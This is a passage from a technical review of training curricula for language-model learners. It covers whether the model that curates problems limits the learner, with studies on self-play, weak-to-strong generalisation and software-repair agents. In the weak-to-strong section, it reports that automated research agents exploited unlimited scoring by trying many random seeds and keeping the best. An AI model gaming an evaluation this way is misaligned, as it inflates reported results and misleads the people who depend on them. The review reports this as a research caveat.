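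To check the rewritten tasks, the team gave them to stronger models with 32 billion parameters. These models solved 94.2 to 96.7 percent of the tasks, depending on the domain, at least once in 16 attempts. The learner had already passed the verifier on the tasks they never solved, so some of those verifiers may be faulty. Rewriting can bring a task within the learner's range, but the acceptance rule admits a new version only after the learner has solved it at least once.

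## The argument that the curator's limits become the learner's

A solvability filter keeps only problems that the curator has solved, which raises the worry that a learner can never become better than the model choosing its problems. The *learned ceiling* is the level of ability at which further training with a given curriculum stops helping. The argument that the curator sets this ceiling has three premises:

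1. The learner improves only through the problems that reach it.
2. Only problems that the curator can solve, check or write reach the learner.
3. Mastering those problems gives the learner no ability beyond the curator's.

If all three are true, the learner can't surpass the curator's ability. However, this conclusion is about solving problems, which is a different ability from checking or writing them. The argument is strongest for a curator that admits only problems it has solved. If a curator can also admit problems that it can write or check but not solve, a learner that masters those problems has surpassed the curator on them.

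### Training that the curator does not control

The first premise is nearly a truism if it covers every problem used in training, but some of those problems may not come from the curator. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In each round, the learner attempted all 3,323 theorems in a fixed target set and easier theorems that a proposer wrote as stepping stones towards the unsolved ones. GPT-5 mini had removed targets that it judged impossible because of errors in their translation into Lean, but a target could stay in the set even if no model had proved it. The learner could therefore learn from a lucky proof of a theorem that the proposer could not prove.

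A developer can do the same for agents by reserving part of each batch for problems that the curator has not solved, such as the 180 tasks that neither model solved in the hypothetical pool of 1,000. This takes a lot of compute, because the learner would gain nothing from most of its attempts at those problems.

Learners also train on more than problems and rewards. Composer 2.5 received written hints about individual steps, which, according to AI Engineer, can be read by a separate teacher or by the learner itself. The first premise holds only if the curator controls the whole mix of problems and the learner gets no other help.

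### Writing and checking without solving

Feature deletion lets a proposer set tasks it may be unable to solve. In mathematics, it can get a similar advantage by starting from the answer and working backwards.

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with integrals. The proposer writes a function F and its derivative f, and the learner must recover F from f alone. An algebra program confirms that differentiating F gives f. In one generated problem, the learner has to integrate (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1)/(2√x). The answer is √x(eˣ − 1) plus a constant. The proposer can derive this problem from its answer with one use of the product rule, but the learner needs insight or a search to find the answer.

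The proposer and the learner both started from Qwen3-4B-Base, but the problems were also hard for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. After three rounds, the learner's accuracy on competition integrals rose from 28.8 to 51.0 percent. Ordinary GRPO reached 38.8 percent, and R-Zero, an earlier self-play method that does not independently check each problem, reached 30.5 percent.

Working backwards from a known answer can still require a solver. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a number in an existing problem and asks the learner to find it, so the developer knows the answer in advance. But the new wording may be ambiguous or give the number away. To catch this, a language model attempts each problem, and the method keeps only those where the model's answer matches the hidden number. Like other solvability filters, this one also discards valid problems that the model cannot solve.

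Formal proof most completely separates the ability to pose a problem from the ability to solve it. The proposer writes only a statement, and the Lean compiler can check any proof of it, however hard the proof was to find. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network. They show that if the network is well connected, a prover and a proposer together can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. Their result assumes certain guarantees about what a prover can do after training, so it shows that a ceiling isn't inevitable, but not that current models have none.

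Outside formal proof, the evidence that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it first appears. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right. But a judge that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

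The gap also depends on the task. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) finds that most hard search tasks are easier to check than to solve, and that the difference grows as the tasks get harder. Identifying a video game from a few obscure clues can take a long search, while checking a suggested game against the clues takes only a few queries. But the paper also notes that writing a program can be much easier than verifying that it has no security flaws.

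Many agent tasks also have no verifier until someone writes one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that models are much worse at listing every acceptable answer than at judging one. If a curator overlooks a valid way to add discount codes when writing the tests, a learner that uses it gets no reward for a correct solution. The tests can therefore pass the curator's limits on to the learner, even if the curator never has to solve the task.

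### How repeated attempts extend the curator's reach

Even a curator that admits only problems it has solved can go beyond its usual performance by trying more than once. If it solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table gives the share of problems that a filter would admit at different values of q:

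| Curator's pass rate q | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 23% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Such a filter is therefore limited to problems the curator can solve at least once, even if it can't solve them reliably. But at the rollout times in *Dockerless*, 64 attempts take about 41 hours of agent time. The curator can stop at its first success, but that still takes 20 attempts on average when q = 0.05 and 1,000 when q = 0.001. More attempts don't help when q is zero, for example because the curator lacks a fact that the task requires.

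### What a learner can gain beyond the curator

Problems with a low q also count against the third premise, that mastering the curator's problems gives no ability beyond the curator's. If the curator solves a problem 5 percent of the time and the learner learns to solve it 95 percent of the time, the learner has become much better at it than the curator.

Such gains in reliability compound on long tasks. A curator that completes each stage of a ten-stage task 80 percent of the time would finish the whole task in about 11 percent of attempts. A learner that has practised each stage until it succeeds 98 percent of the time would finish in about 82 percent, if its skill at the separate stages carries over to the whole task.

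A learner can surpass its curator because its reward depends on the verifier, not on how closely it resembles the curator. Distillation, by contrast, trains one model to match another's output probabilities, so it penalizes any difference from the teacher, including an improvement. If a curriculum trains the learner only by distillation, the teacher's ability is close to a hard limit on the learner's.

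Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use a weaker teacher without imposing this cap. Their method starts with the update computed from the verifier's reward. It multiplies the part of that update lying along the direction in which the teacher changed during its own training by 1 + λ, where λ is never negative. The adjusted update is zero only if the original was zero, so the teacher affects how fast the learner moves but adds no new stopping point. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter learner reached the teacher's level in 33 to 67 percent fewer updates than with GRPO and then surpassed it, while plain distillation levelled off.

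Learners can also combine skills in ways that their training problems did not require. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, leaving out all those with solutions of the form A/B + C and longer puzzles built on that form. The model still learned to produce these solutions. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely matched them to the right puzzles. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems made by linking two originals scored 69.4 percent on chains of three, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary training on the separate problems.

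Other experiments suggest the learner needs at least some combined problems to start from. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five calculations. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if the model had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, but not at all if it had learned only the individual calculations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practising operations on data structures one at a time is not enough to learn how to combine them. A curator may therefore have to supply combinations, though they can be shorter than the ones the learner eventually solves.

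Training on easier problems helps only to a limited extent with harder ones. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems at the two lowest levels of complexity and found consistent gains at level 3, but in one comparison accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 percent. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, also finds little transfer between distant levels in either direction. For agents, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training on hard tasks generally helped more than training on easy ones, with a difference of 8.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model on household tasks. A learner can therefore improve somewhat beyond the hardest problems in its curriculum, but a curator that can supply only easy problems still limits it.

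### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known evidence that a model can surpass its supervisor comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labelled a set of examples, and a much stronger model trained on those labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*:

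(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score).

The strong ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the strong ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

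GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, and no method worked well everywhere.

Later work has improved on these results, though not yet convincingly at scale. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor of which weak labels are correct and discards the rest. Each student then teaches a larger one, and the gains compound along the chain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. On the task of predicting preferences between chatbot answers, two of the human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap after a week of tuning earlier methods, while the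 agents recovered 97 percent in five days. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and they sometimes exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. When the team applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

These experiments refute the general claim that a model cannot surpass its source of supervision. They are weaker evidence about curricula, because the supervisor provided answers instead of problems and the student was the stronger model from the start. Burns and colleagues attribute their results to weak labels drawing out what the student already knows from pretraining. A learner that starts weaker than its curator may have less hidden ability to draw out, so it depends more on what it discovers through its own attempts.

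### Running out of useful problems

Despite these objections, the ceiling argument is partly right. Progress slows when the learner nearly always solves every problem the curator can supply, because few groups of attempts are then informative. This happens whether the learner is weaker or stronger than the curator at that point.

Bailey and colleagues observed this effect directly in a version of their experiment where the proposer did not train. As the learner mastered the proposer's theorems, steadily fewer of them were useful for training, until the method was little different from reinforcement learning on the target theorems alone. *Search Self-play* (2025) reports the same effect for agents that answer questions by searching, where the learner's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9 with a fixed proposer.

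Training the proposer can renew the supply of problems, but the new ones may not be useful. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, over 80 percent of its theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". These theorems were hard to prove but did little to help the learner with its targets. The full method therefore added a *guide*, a copy of the starting model that scored each theorem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved target. The full method solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

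After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter learner had solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison favors the learner, which made eight attempts at each target in every round, or about 1,600 in total, while the larger model made four. But the learner, the proposer and the guide all started from the same small model, so nothing in the system was stronger than the learner at the outset. By contrast, *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that two roles trained from one model often stall together near the limit of that model's knowledge, and suggests bringing in a stronger teacher at that point.

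The word "ceiling" can refer to three different outcomes. A *hard cap* is a level the learner cannot exceed however long it trains on the curriculum, as with pure distillation. In a *slowdown*, the learner keeps improving but each gain takes more rollouts than the last, and fresh problems can restore the pace. A *coverage gap* means that the learner never sees some kinds of problem, so it can outperform the curator on most tasks and still fail at those.

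*GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coverage gap arises in training for customer-service agents. An airline's cancellation rules depend on the ticket type, the time since booking and the customer's insurance, and changing a booking can alter which rules apply. If a proposer keeps only the tasks it solves straight away, it loses a disproportionate number of those that combine several rules. The paper's method tries to repair failed tasks instead of discarding them, and learners trained with it can outperform the proposer.

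A plateau in the learner's score does not show which of these has happened, or whether the curator caused it. Training can make a model's attempts so similar that it either always solves a problem or never does, which removes the informative groups even from a good curriculum. Bailey and colleagues found this with one standard training algorithm, and adding the proposer's theorems helped only after they changed the algorithm.

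### The separate dispute over the base model's abilities

Another argument is that the *base model*, the learner before reinforcement learning, sets the ceiling. If so, a stronger curator cannot raise it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as k increased. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, while distillation from a stronger model did add new ones.

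Work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) replied that longer and more carefully controlled training does let a model solve new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* takes a middle position. On mathematics problems, ordinary training lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the base models, while the paper's curriculum raised it by 9.8. But each of the curriculum's three rounds included a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the learner's limit, so some of the gain may come from imitation rather than the choice of problems.

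Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that agents acting over many turns might escape the limit. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. Training gained five questions and lost one. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues link the improvement to the sequential searches, but training also gained five questions and lost one when the two searches were independent.

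Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. Yet their individual actions were no better on average. On a programming task, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8 percent of the situations tested. It was better at recovering from mistakes, succeeding 38.5 percent of the time when started just after an error, compared with 22.9 percent for the base model. The trained agents' advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when agents had only a few turns.

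This helps explain how training can add abilities even when the base model might have taken every action itself. If a task takes 40 steps and the base model makes the right choice half the time at each, it would complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. Sampling k attempts would almost never produce a success at any realistic value of k, so the base model's theoretical limit has little practical meaning for long tasks.

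Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has also disputed the idea of a ceiling. In July 2026, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, wrote that their model's gains "challenge the idea of a 'post-training ceiling'". SWE-1.7 started from Kimi K2.7, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 |
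|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (Cognition's own) | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 |

The gains are good evidence that further rounds of reinforcement learning can still improve a model after the first. They do not settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues, who also expect pass rates to rise and whose claim is about success over many attempts. They also do not show how much a better curriculum contributed. Cognition filtered out tasks with little learning signal, but it also changed how the model samples its attempts so that they stay varied. It credits such changes with letting training continue well past the point where earlier runs had stalled.

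## Experiments that vary the strength of the curator

Testing whether a stronger curator produces a better learner requires training the same learner several times, with the same procedure and amount of data, and changing only the curator. Few published experiments come close. Two from late 2026 do, one on customer-service agents and one on software repair, and their results differ. In several other experiments, the learner writes its own problems, which gives some idea of how far training can go without a stronger model.

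### Two proposers for customer-service agents

Ping and colleagues designed *GRADUS* to avoid the bias that arises when a proposer keeps only the customer-service tasks it solves on the first try. A proposer that applies each rule correctly 85 percent of the time would solve 85 percent of one-rule tasks, but only 44 percent of five-rule tasks. It would therefore keep one-rule tasks nearly twice as often, and the training set would lean towards easy tasks even if the developer had asked for an equal mix.

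Their method plans what a task should teach before writing the task itself:

1. A language model reads the environment's policies, code and data formats. For each action, it lists the conditions that permit or forbid it and the consequences of each outcome. Ping and colleagues call these entries *guarded operators*.
2. The proposer combines the entries into *blueprints*, which are outlines of tasks with no names or dates filled in. A running tally of the rule outcomes already covered steers it towards the missing ones.
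3. A program deepens each blueprint by choosing one of three extensions at random: an action that changes what a later action may do, an unrelated second request, or the same action repeated over a set of items. The proposer writes the extension, or declines if it would make no sense.
4. The proposer rewords the customer's request to make it harder to interpret, for example by adding ambiguity or pressure, but keeps the required actions the same.
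5. The proposer fills in real records and writes a reference solution. An agent that cannot see this solution then attempts the task with a simulated customer, several times in parallel and with feedback between attempts.
6. A program replays the reference solution and the agent's actions from the same starting state. If the results match and the policy checks pass, the task enters the training set with the agent's attempt as a demonstration. Otherwise a model works out whether the task or the attempt was at fault, and the faulty part goes back for repair.

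One blueprint began with a customer who wants to cancel an old, uninsured economy booking, which the airline's rules forbid. But the rules allow customers to upgrade to business class and to cancel business bookings. The first extension required the agent to work out that it could upgrade the booking and then cancel it. Later extensions added a baggage change on another booking, a replacement flight with no seats left, and an instruction to cancel every booking except one.

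The first concrete version of this task failed verification. The reference solution assumed that the customer had already flown part of one trip, so the agent should refuse to cancel it. But the records showed that the airline had cancelled the flight, and the agent had correctly cancelled the booking. A simple filter would have discarded the task. The first repair used a different customer, whose flight had landed. The second specified that the customer would accept only a direct replacement flight, and this third version passed.

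Most of the tasks recovered through repair were difficult. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41 percent of those accepted in the first round, but 75 percent of those recovered in the second and 83 percent of those recovered in the third.

Ping and colleagues ran the whole procedure with two proposers, Qwen3-235B and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the learners on six sets of tasks, three from airline, retail and telecom customer service and three for an in-car voice assistant. These are the average success rates:

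| Model | No curriculum | Qwen3-235B as proposer | Opus 4.5 as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer itself | – | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B learner, supervised training | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B learner, supervised training | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B learner, then reinforcement learning | – | – | 0.86 |

The stronger proposer raised the smaller learner's average by 14 points and the larger one's by 11. Learners also outscored their proposers, which counts against the claim that the curator's ability is a hard cap. The 30-billion-parameter learner outscored Qwen3-235B after supervised training alone, but it had started only five points behind. To outscore Opus 4.5, the learner also needed reinforcement learning, and nearly all of its final lead came from the in-car hallucination tasks, where it scored 0.91 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.64. On the other five sets, the two models'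 averages were almost identical, at 0.85 and 0.84.

This is partly because the learners trained on the proposer's best solutions. On the airline tasks, the proposer, Qwen3-235B, succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts, but it solved 88 percent of tasks when it could make several attempts and receive feedback. Supervised training taught the learners to solve some of these tasks more reliably than the proposer did, and the larger learner solved 69 percent in a single attempt.

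Changing the proposer changed more than the choice of problems, because the same model also wrote the reference solutions and carried out the demonstrations that the learner imitated. Opus 4.5 may therefore have helped mainly by giving better demonstrations. The only reinforcement learning run used the Opus 4.5 curriculum, so there is no comparison of proposers at that stage. An experiment that paired Opus 4.5's tasks with Qwen3-235B's demonstrations would help to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the demonstrations.

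The Opus 4.5 curriculum was also larger, with 3,598 tasks for supervised training against 2,503, but size cannot explain the whole difference. The telecom curricula were similar in size (414 and 370 tasks), yet the smaller learner scored 0.92 with one and 0.64 with the other. For the airline domain, the two proposers supplied 698 and 699 tasks, and the smaller learner scored 0.71 with both.

There is some evidence that the problems themselves differed. On the retail tasks, the two proposers covered about the same number of rule outcomes, but one produced about 1.7 times as many distinct combinations of actions as the other. Ping and colleagues conclude that a proposer's ability matters more for combining actions in new ways than for listing the branches of a policy.

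**The procedure for writing tasks mattered more than the choice of proposer.** Ping and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones, holding Opus 4.5, the smaller learner and the amount of data fixed. The learner averaged 0.45 when Opus 4.5 wrote tasks freely from the policies and tool descriptions, 0.51 when tasks were built from a graph of the tools, 0.59 when they were written to fit the environment after exploring it, and 0.76 with the full method. The choice of procedure moved the average by up to 31 points, about twice the effect of the choice of proposer. Tasks from Qwen3-235B with the full procedure trained the learner about as well (0.62) as tasks from Opus 4.5 with the best of the simpler ones. Jiao and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-5.2, whose problems became much more useful when it followed their cycle of drafting and checking.

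Removing parts of the method shows which ones contributed. These tests used Qwen3-235B as proposer and the larger learner. On in-car tasks with ambiguous requests, the full method scored 0.60. Without the guarded operators it scored 0.45, without the rewording 0.46, without the tally 0.52 and without the extensions 0.55. On the telecom tasks, Ping and colleagues added the checks one at a time:

| Checks during task construction | Telecom success rate |
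|---|---|
| Learner before training | 0.38 |
| None, first attempt used as the demonstration | 0.65 |
| Several attempts in parallel | 0.68 |
| Feedback between attempts | 0.71 |
| Repair of faulty tasks | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came before any checking. The argument about bias towards easy tasks is convincing, and the repaired tasks were harder, but repairing tasks instead of discarding them improved the learner's score by only four points, about as much as scores vary between evaluation runs.

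A further test shows that a proposer can write valid tasks that it often fails. Opus 4.5 extended existing benchmark tasks, and Ping and colleagues kept the new tasks that it solved in at most five of eight attempts. On those that both human annotators accepted as correct, its success rate was 52 percent for airline, 60 percent for retail and 43 percent for the in-car assistant, compared with 85 to 89 percent on the original tasks. Each new task still needed a verified solution, so the usual limit of a solvability filter also applies.

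### Changing the teacher in software repair

The other experiment varies a model that selects problems instead of writing them. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct to repair bugs that a proposer, started from the same model, planted in working repositories. A separate model, the *teacher*, does not learn during the run. It attempts the bugs that the learner does not always fix, and the results determine how the training uses each one:

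- If the learner fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds in at least two of four, the learner imitates the teacher's successful repairs.
- After this imitation, the learner attempts the tasks again. Those with mixed results go into GRPO, as long as the teacher's success rate is higher than the learner's.

The proposer earns a reward of 1 for a bug that qualifies for either use and 0 for a valid bug that qualifies for neither. It loses up to 1 for an invalid bug. Training with this reward made its bugs easier overall. The share that the learner fixed in all four attempts rose from 8.7 to 24.0 percent, and the share that the teacher fixed in all four rose from 39.1 to 60.0 percent. This adjustment makes sense if most of the early bugs were too hard, and in a preliminary test the learner had failed every attempt on 47 of 63 bugs.

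Liang and colleagues then swapped the teacher and kept the rest of the method. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro, where the untrained learner solved 27.7 percent:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Learner after round 1 | Learner after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.8-35B-A3B | 44.6 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.2 | 29.9 | 31.1 |
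| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 together | 38.5 and 44.6 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek together | 38.5 and 51.2 | 30.2 | 31.4 |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest learner, but the final scores differ by less than a point, which is about as much as the learner's score varied between evaluation runs. Liang and colleagues suggest that the strongest teacher's demonstrations may have suited the learner less well. The table is better evidence that a 13-point gap between teachers had no measurable effect on the learner than that a stronger teacher did harm. The training was also very short, with only 36 examples for imitation and nine groups of attempts for GRPO in the first round, so the teachers had little chance to produce different results.

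They also tried Qwen3.5-9B, a teacher slightly weaker than the learner. It solved 192 of the 731 benchmark tasks, while the untrained learner solved 199. On the 688 tasks that all the models completed, training with this teacher raised the learner's total from 195 to 208. A weaker model can plausibly help because it may solve some tasks that the learner cannot. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* found large differences of this kind between two leading models. But the gain of 13 tasks is small. Training with the default teacher changed the outcome on 109 tasks: the learner gained 65 and lost 44. If a similar number changed here, a net gain of at least 13 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

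How the training used the teacher appears to have mattered more than the choice of teacher. After two rounds, self-play without a teacher reached 29.1 percent. A version that imitated the teacher on every task the teacher solved and the learner failed, but did not compare success rates when choosing tasks for GRPO, reached 29.9 percent. The full method reached 31.7 percent. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, which were not part of the training, the three scores were 13.1, 14.7 and 17.2.

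The comparison also had to include the current learner. In one variant, the system selected tasks by the gap between two fixed models, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.5. About 42 percent of the tasks it chose in the first round did not meet the rule for the actual learner. The learner scored 28.2 percent after that round, no better than the 28.5 percent before it.

In *LLMZero* (2026), by contrast, the strength of the outside model had a large effect. This model uses measurements from reinforcement learning runs to search for a good training strategy, but doesn't choose the problems. With only this model varied, the trained system scored 39.5 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, 55.5 percent with Sonnet 4.6 and 61.5 percent with Opus 4.8. Default GRPO, with no search, scored 44.0 percent, so searching with Haiku was worse than not searching. One possible reason for the difference between the papers is that a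 verifier screens the teacher's repairs in *SWE-growth*, so a weak teacher supplies fewer useful examples but few wrong ones. *LLMZero* has no such way to reject a bad training strategy before a run uses compute on it.

### The same model before and after training

A developer can also vary a curator's strength by using one model at two stages of its training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Trainee to Trainer* with grid puzzles, in which several pieces must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. A program generates the puzzles from a short configuration that sets the share of puzzles at each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10, the share of cells that are holes, and how often one piece has to wait for another.

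The learner, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for three rounds on 4,000 two-piece puzzles per round. Between rounds, a designer model read a breakdown of the learner's failures at each grid size and wrote the next configuration. The designer was either the learner's latest checkpoint or the original Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues tested the results on puzzles with more pieces than any in training, and these are the percentages of valid solutions:

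| Training | 3 pieces | 4 pieces | 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| One random configuration | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Configurations by the original model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Configurations by the latest checkpoint | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

In its first redesign, the original model dropped every grid larger than 6×6. The trained checkpoint kept all eight sizes but concentrated on those just within the learner's reach. It gave the largest, where the learner was failing, only 5 percent of the puzzles and later 3 percent.

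Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses. But the designer received a report of the failures and did not have to discover them, so the checkpoint may have done well because it understood the puzzles better. In that case, another model that was good at the puzzles might have done equally well.

The result also depends on the designer's prompt. Adding a full description of the training algorithm and its settings lowered the three-piece score from 51.7 to 38.8 percent, below the score for a random configuration. That drop is twice as large as the change from replacing the designer. The published scores don't include any measure of variation between training runs.

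The published results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the 4-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger GPT and Gemini models as an environment designer. They include the larger models' scores at solving the puzzles, such as 32.5 percent for GPT-5.4 with three pieces, but no score for a learner trained on configurations that one of those models wrote. The paper therefore leaves untested whether a stronger outside designer would do better than the learner's own checkpoint.

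### Learners that write all their own problems

In *self-play*, the proposer and the learner start from the same model, as they did in *GenEnv*. The proposer therefore starts out no stronger than the learner, and its reward has to keep the problems useful. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common choice is to reward the proposer with 1 − s when s, the share of the learner's attempts that succeed, is neither 0 nor 1. Harder problems then bring a higher reward, as long as the learner solves them at least once.

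This form of reward goes back to Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which one model writes coding tasks and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. R-Zero, from the same year, trains a challenger and a solver together on several kinds of reasoning. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that such systems cannot gain knowledge beyond the rules of their environment and what the model already knows. A model that practises only with an interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have built into real software. R-Zero's small gain in Lai and colleagues' experiment with integrals suggests that a lack of verification can also limit these systems.

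**Self-play in real repositories.** Wei and colleagues addressed the first limit by having a model with 32 billion parameters work in real codebases. In one role it plants a bug, writes a script that runs the tests, and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch the bug. In the other role it repairs the code, with the removed tests as its description of the task. Some failed repairs become new starting points, which adds bugs of the kind the model makes by accident. The proposer's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the learner always or never repairs, and otherwise

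1 − 1.8s.

The reward is highest for the lowest success rate above zero, but a proposer that aims too low will often get no successes and receive the penalty. With eight attempts and a true pass rate of p, the expected reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸. This peaks at p ≈ 0.26, close to the 0.2 or so that Wei and colleagues give.

*Tool-R0* uses a more forgiving rule. Its proposer invents a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct tool call. The difficulty part of its reward is 1 when the learner succeeds in between 25 and 75 percent of attempts. The reward falls off gradually outside that range and is zero if no attempt succeeds. The table compares the rewards for problems that the learner attempts eight times:

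| Successes in 8 attempts | Common rule, 1 − s | Wei and colleagues | *Tool-R0*, difficulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| 8 | none | −0.80 | 0.11 |

Both systems improved substantially without a stronger model. Wei and colleagues' learner gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained in the same environments on issues and tests prepared by people. In *Tool-R0*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved its average score on five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8. When the same model was trained on any of four existing datasets instead, it averaged between 43.6 and 46.1.

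The two studies had different results when they removed the difficulty reward. Removing it from *Tool-R0* lowered the average from 47.8 to 43.5. Wei and colleagues found almost no loss when they rewarded the proposer only for valid bugs. They suggest that the proposer can learn little from one noisy number about how to write a better bug. The instructions mattered more in their system. When they only asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes. It did better when they told it to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when some of the bugs instead undid past changes to the code. Real repositories may also supply enough variety and difficulty by themselves, whereas the *Tool-R0* proposer has to invent everything.

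The experiments agree more closely that the proposer should keep changing. Freezing the proposer in *Tool-R0* lowered the average to 41.7. In Wei and colleagues' system, training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than training on newly written ones. That system used one set of weights for both roles. Sharing weights did badly in *Tool-R0*, lowering the average to 30.4. The models differ about twentyfold in size and the tasks have little in common, so neither result settles how to build such a system.

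### When self-play stalls

*Tool-R0* continued training for five rounds with models of three sizes. The smaller models usually peaked around the third round, then levelled off or declined slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end, though it had gained much less than the smaller ones, rising from 44.0 to 48.5 in the main experiment. The paper links the plateau to the limit of the model's own knowledge.

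More source material may postpone the plateau. Liang and colleagues repeated their method with larger pools of real issues as starting points and stopped when scores on a separate development set levelled off. The learner reached 32.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro with 101 issues, 32.6 percent with 400 and 33.3 percent with 1,000. These gains are small, and on the command-line benchmark the learner scored lowest with the largest pool (16.1 percent, against 17.5 and 17.7 with the smaller ones).

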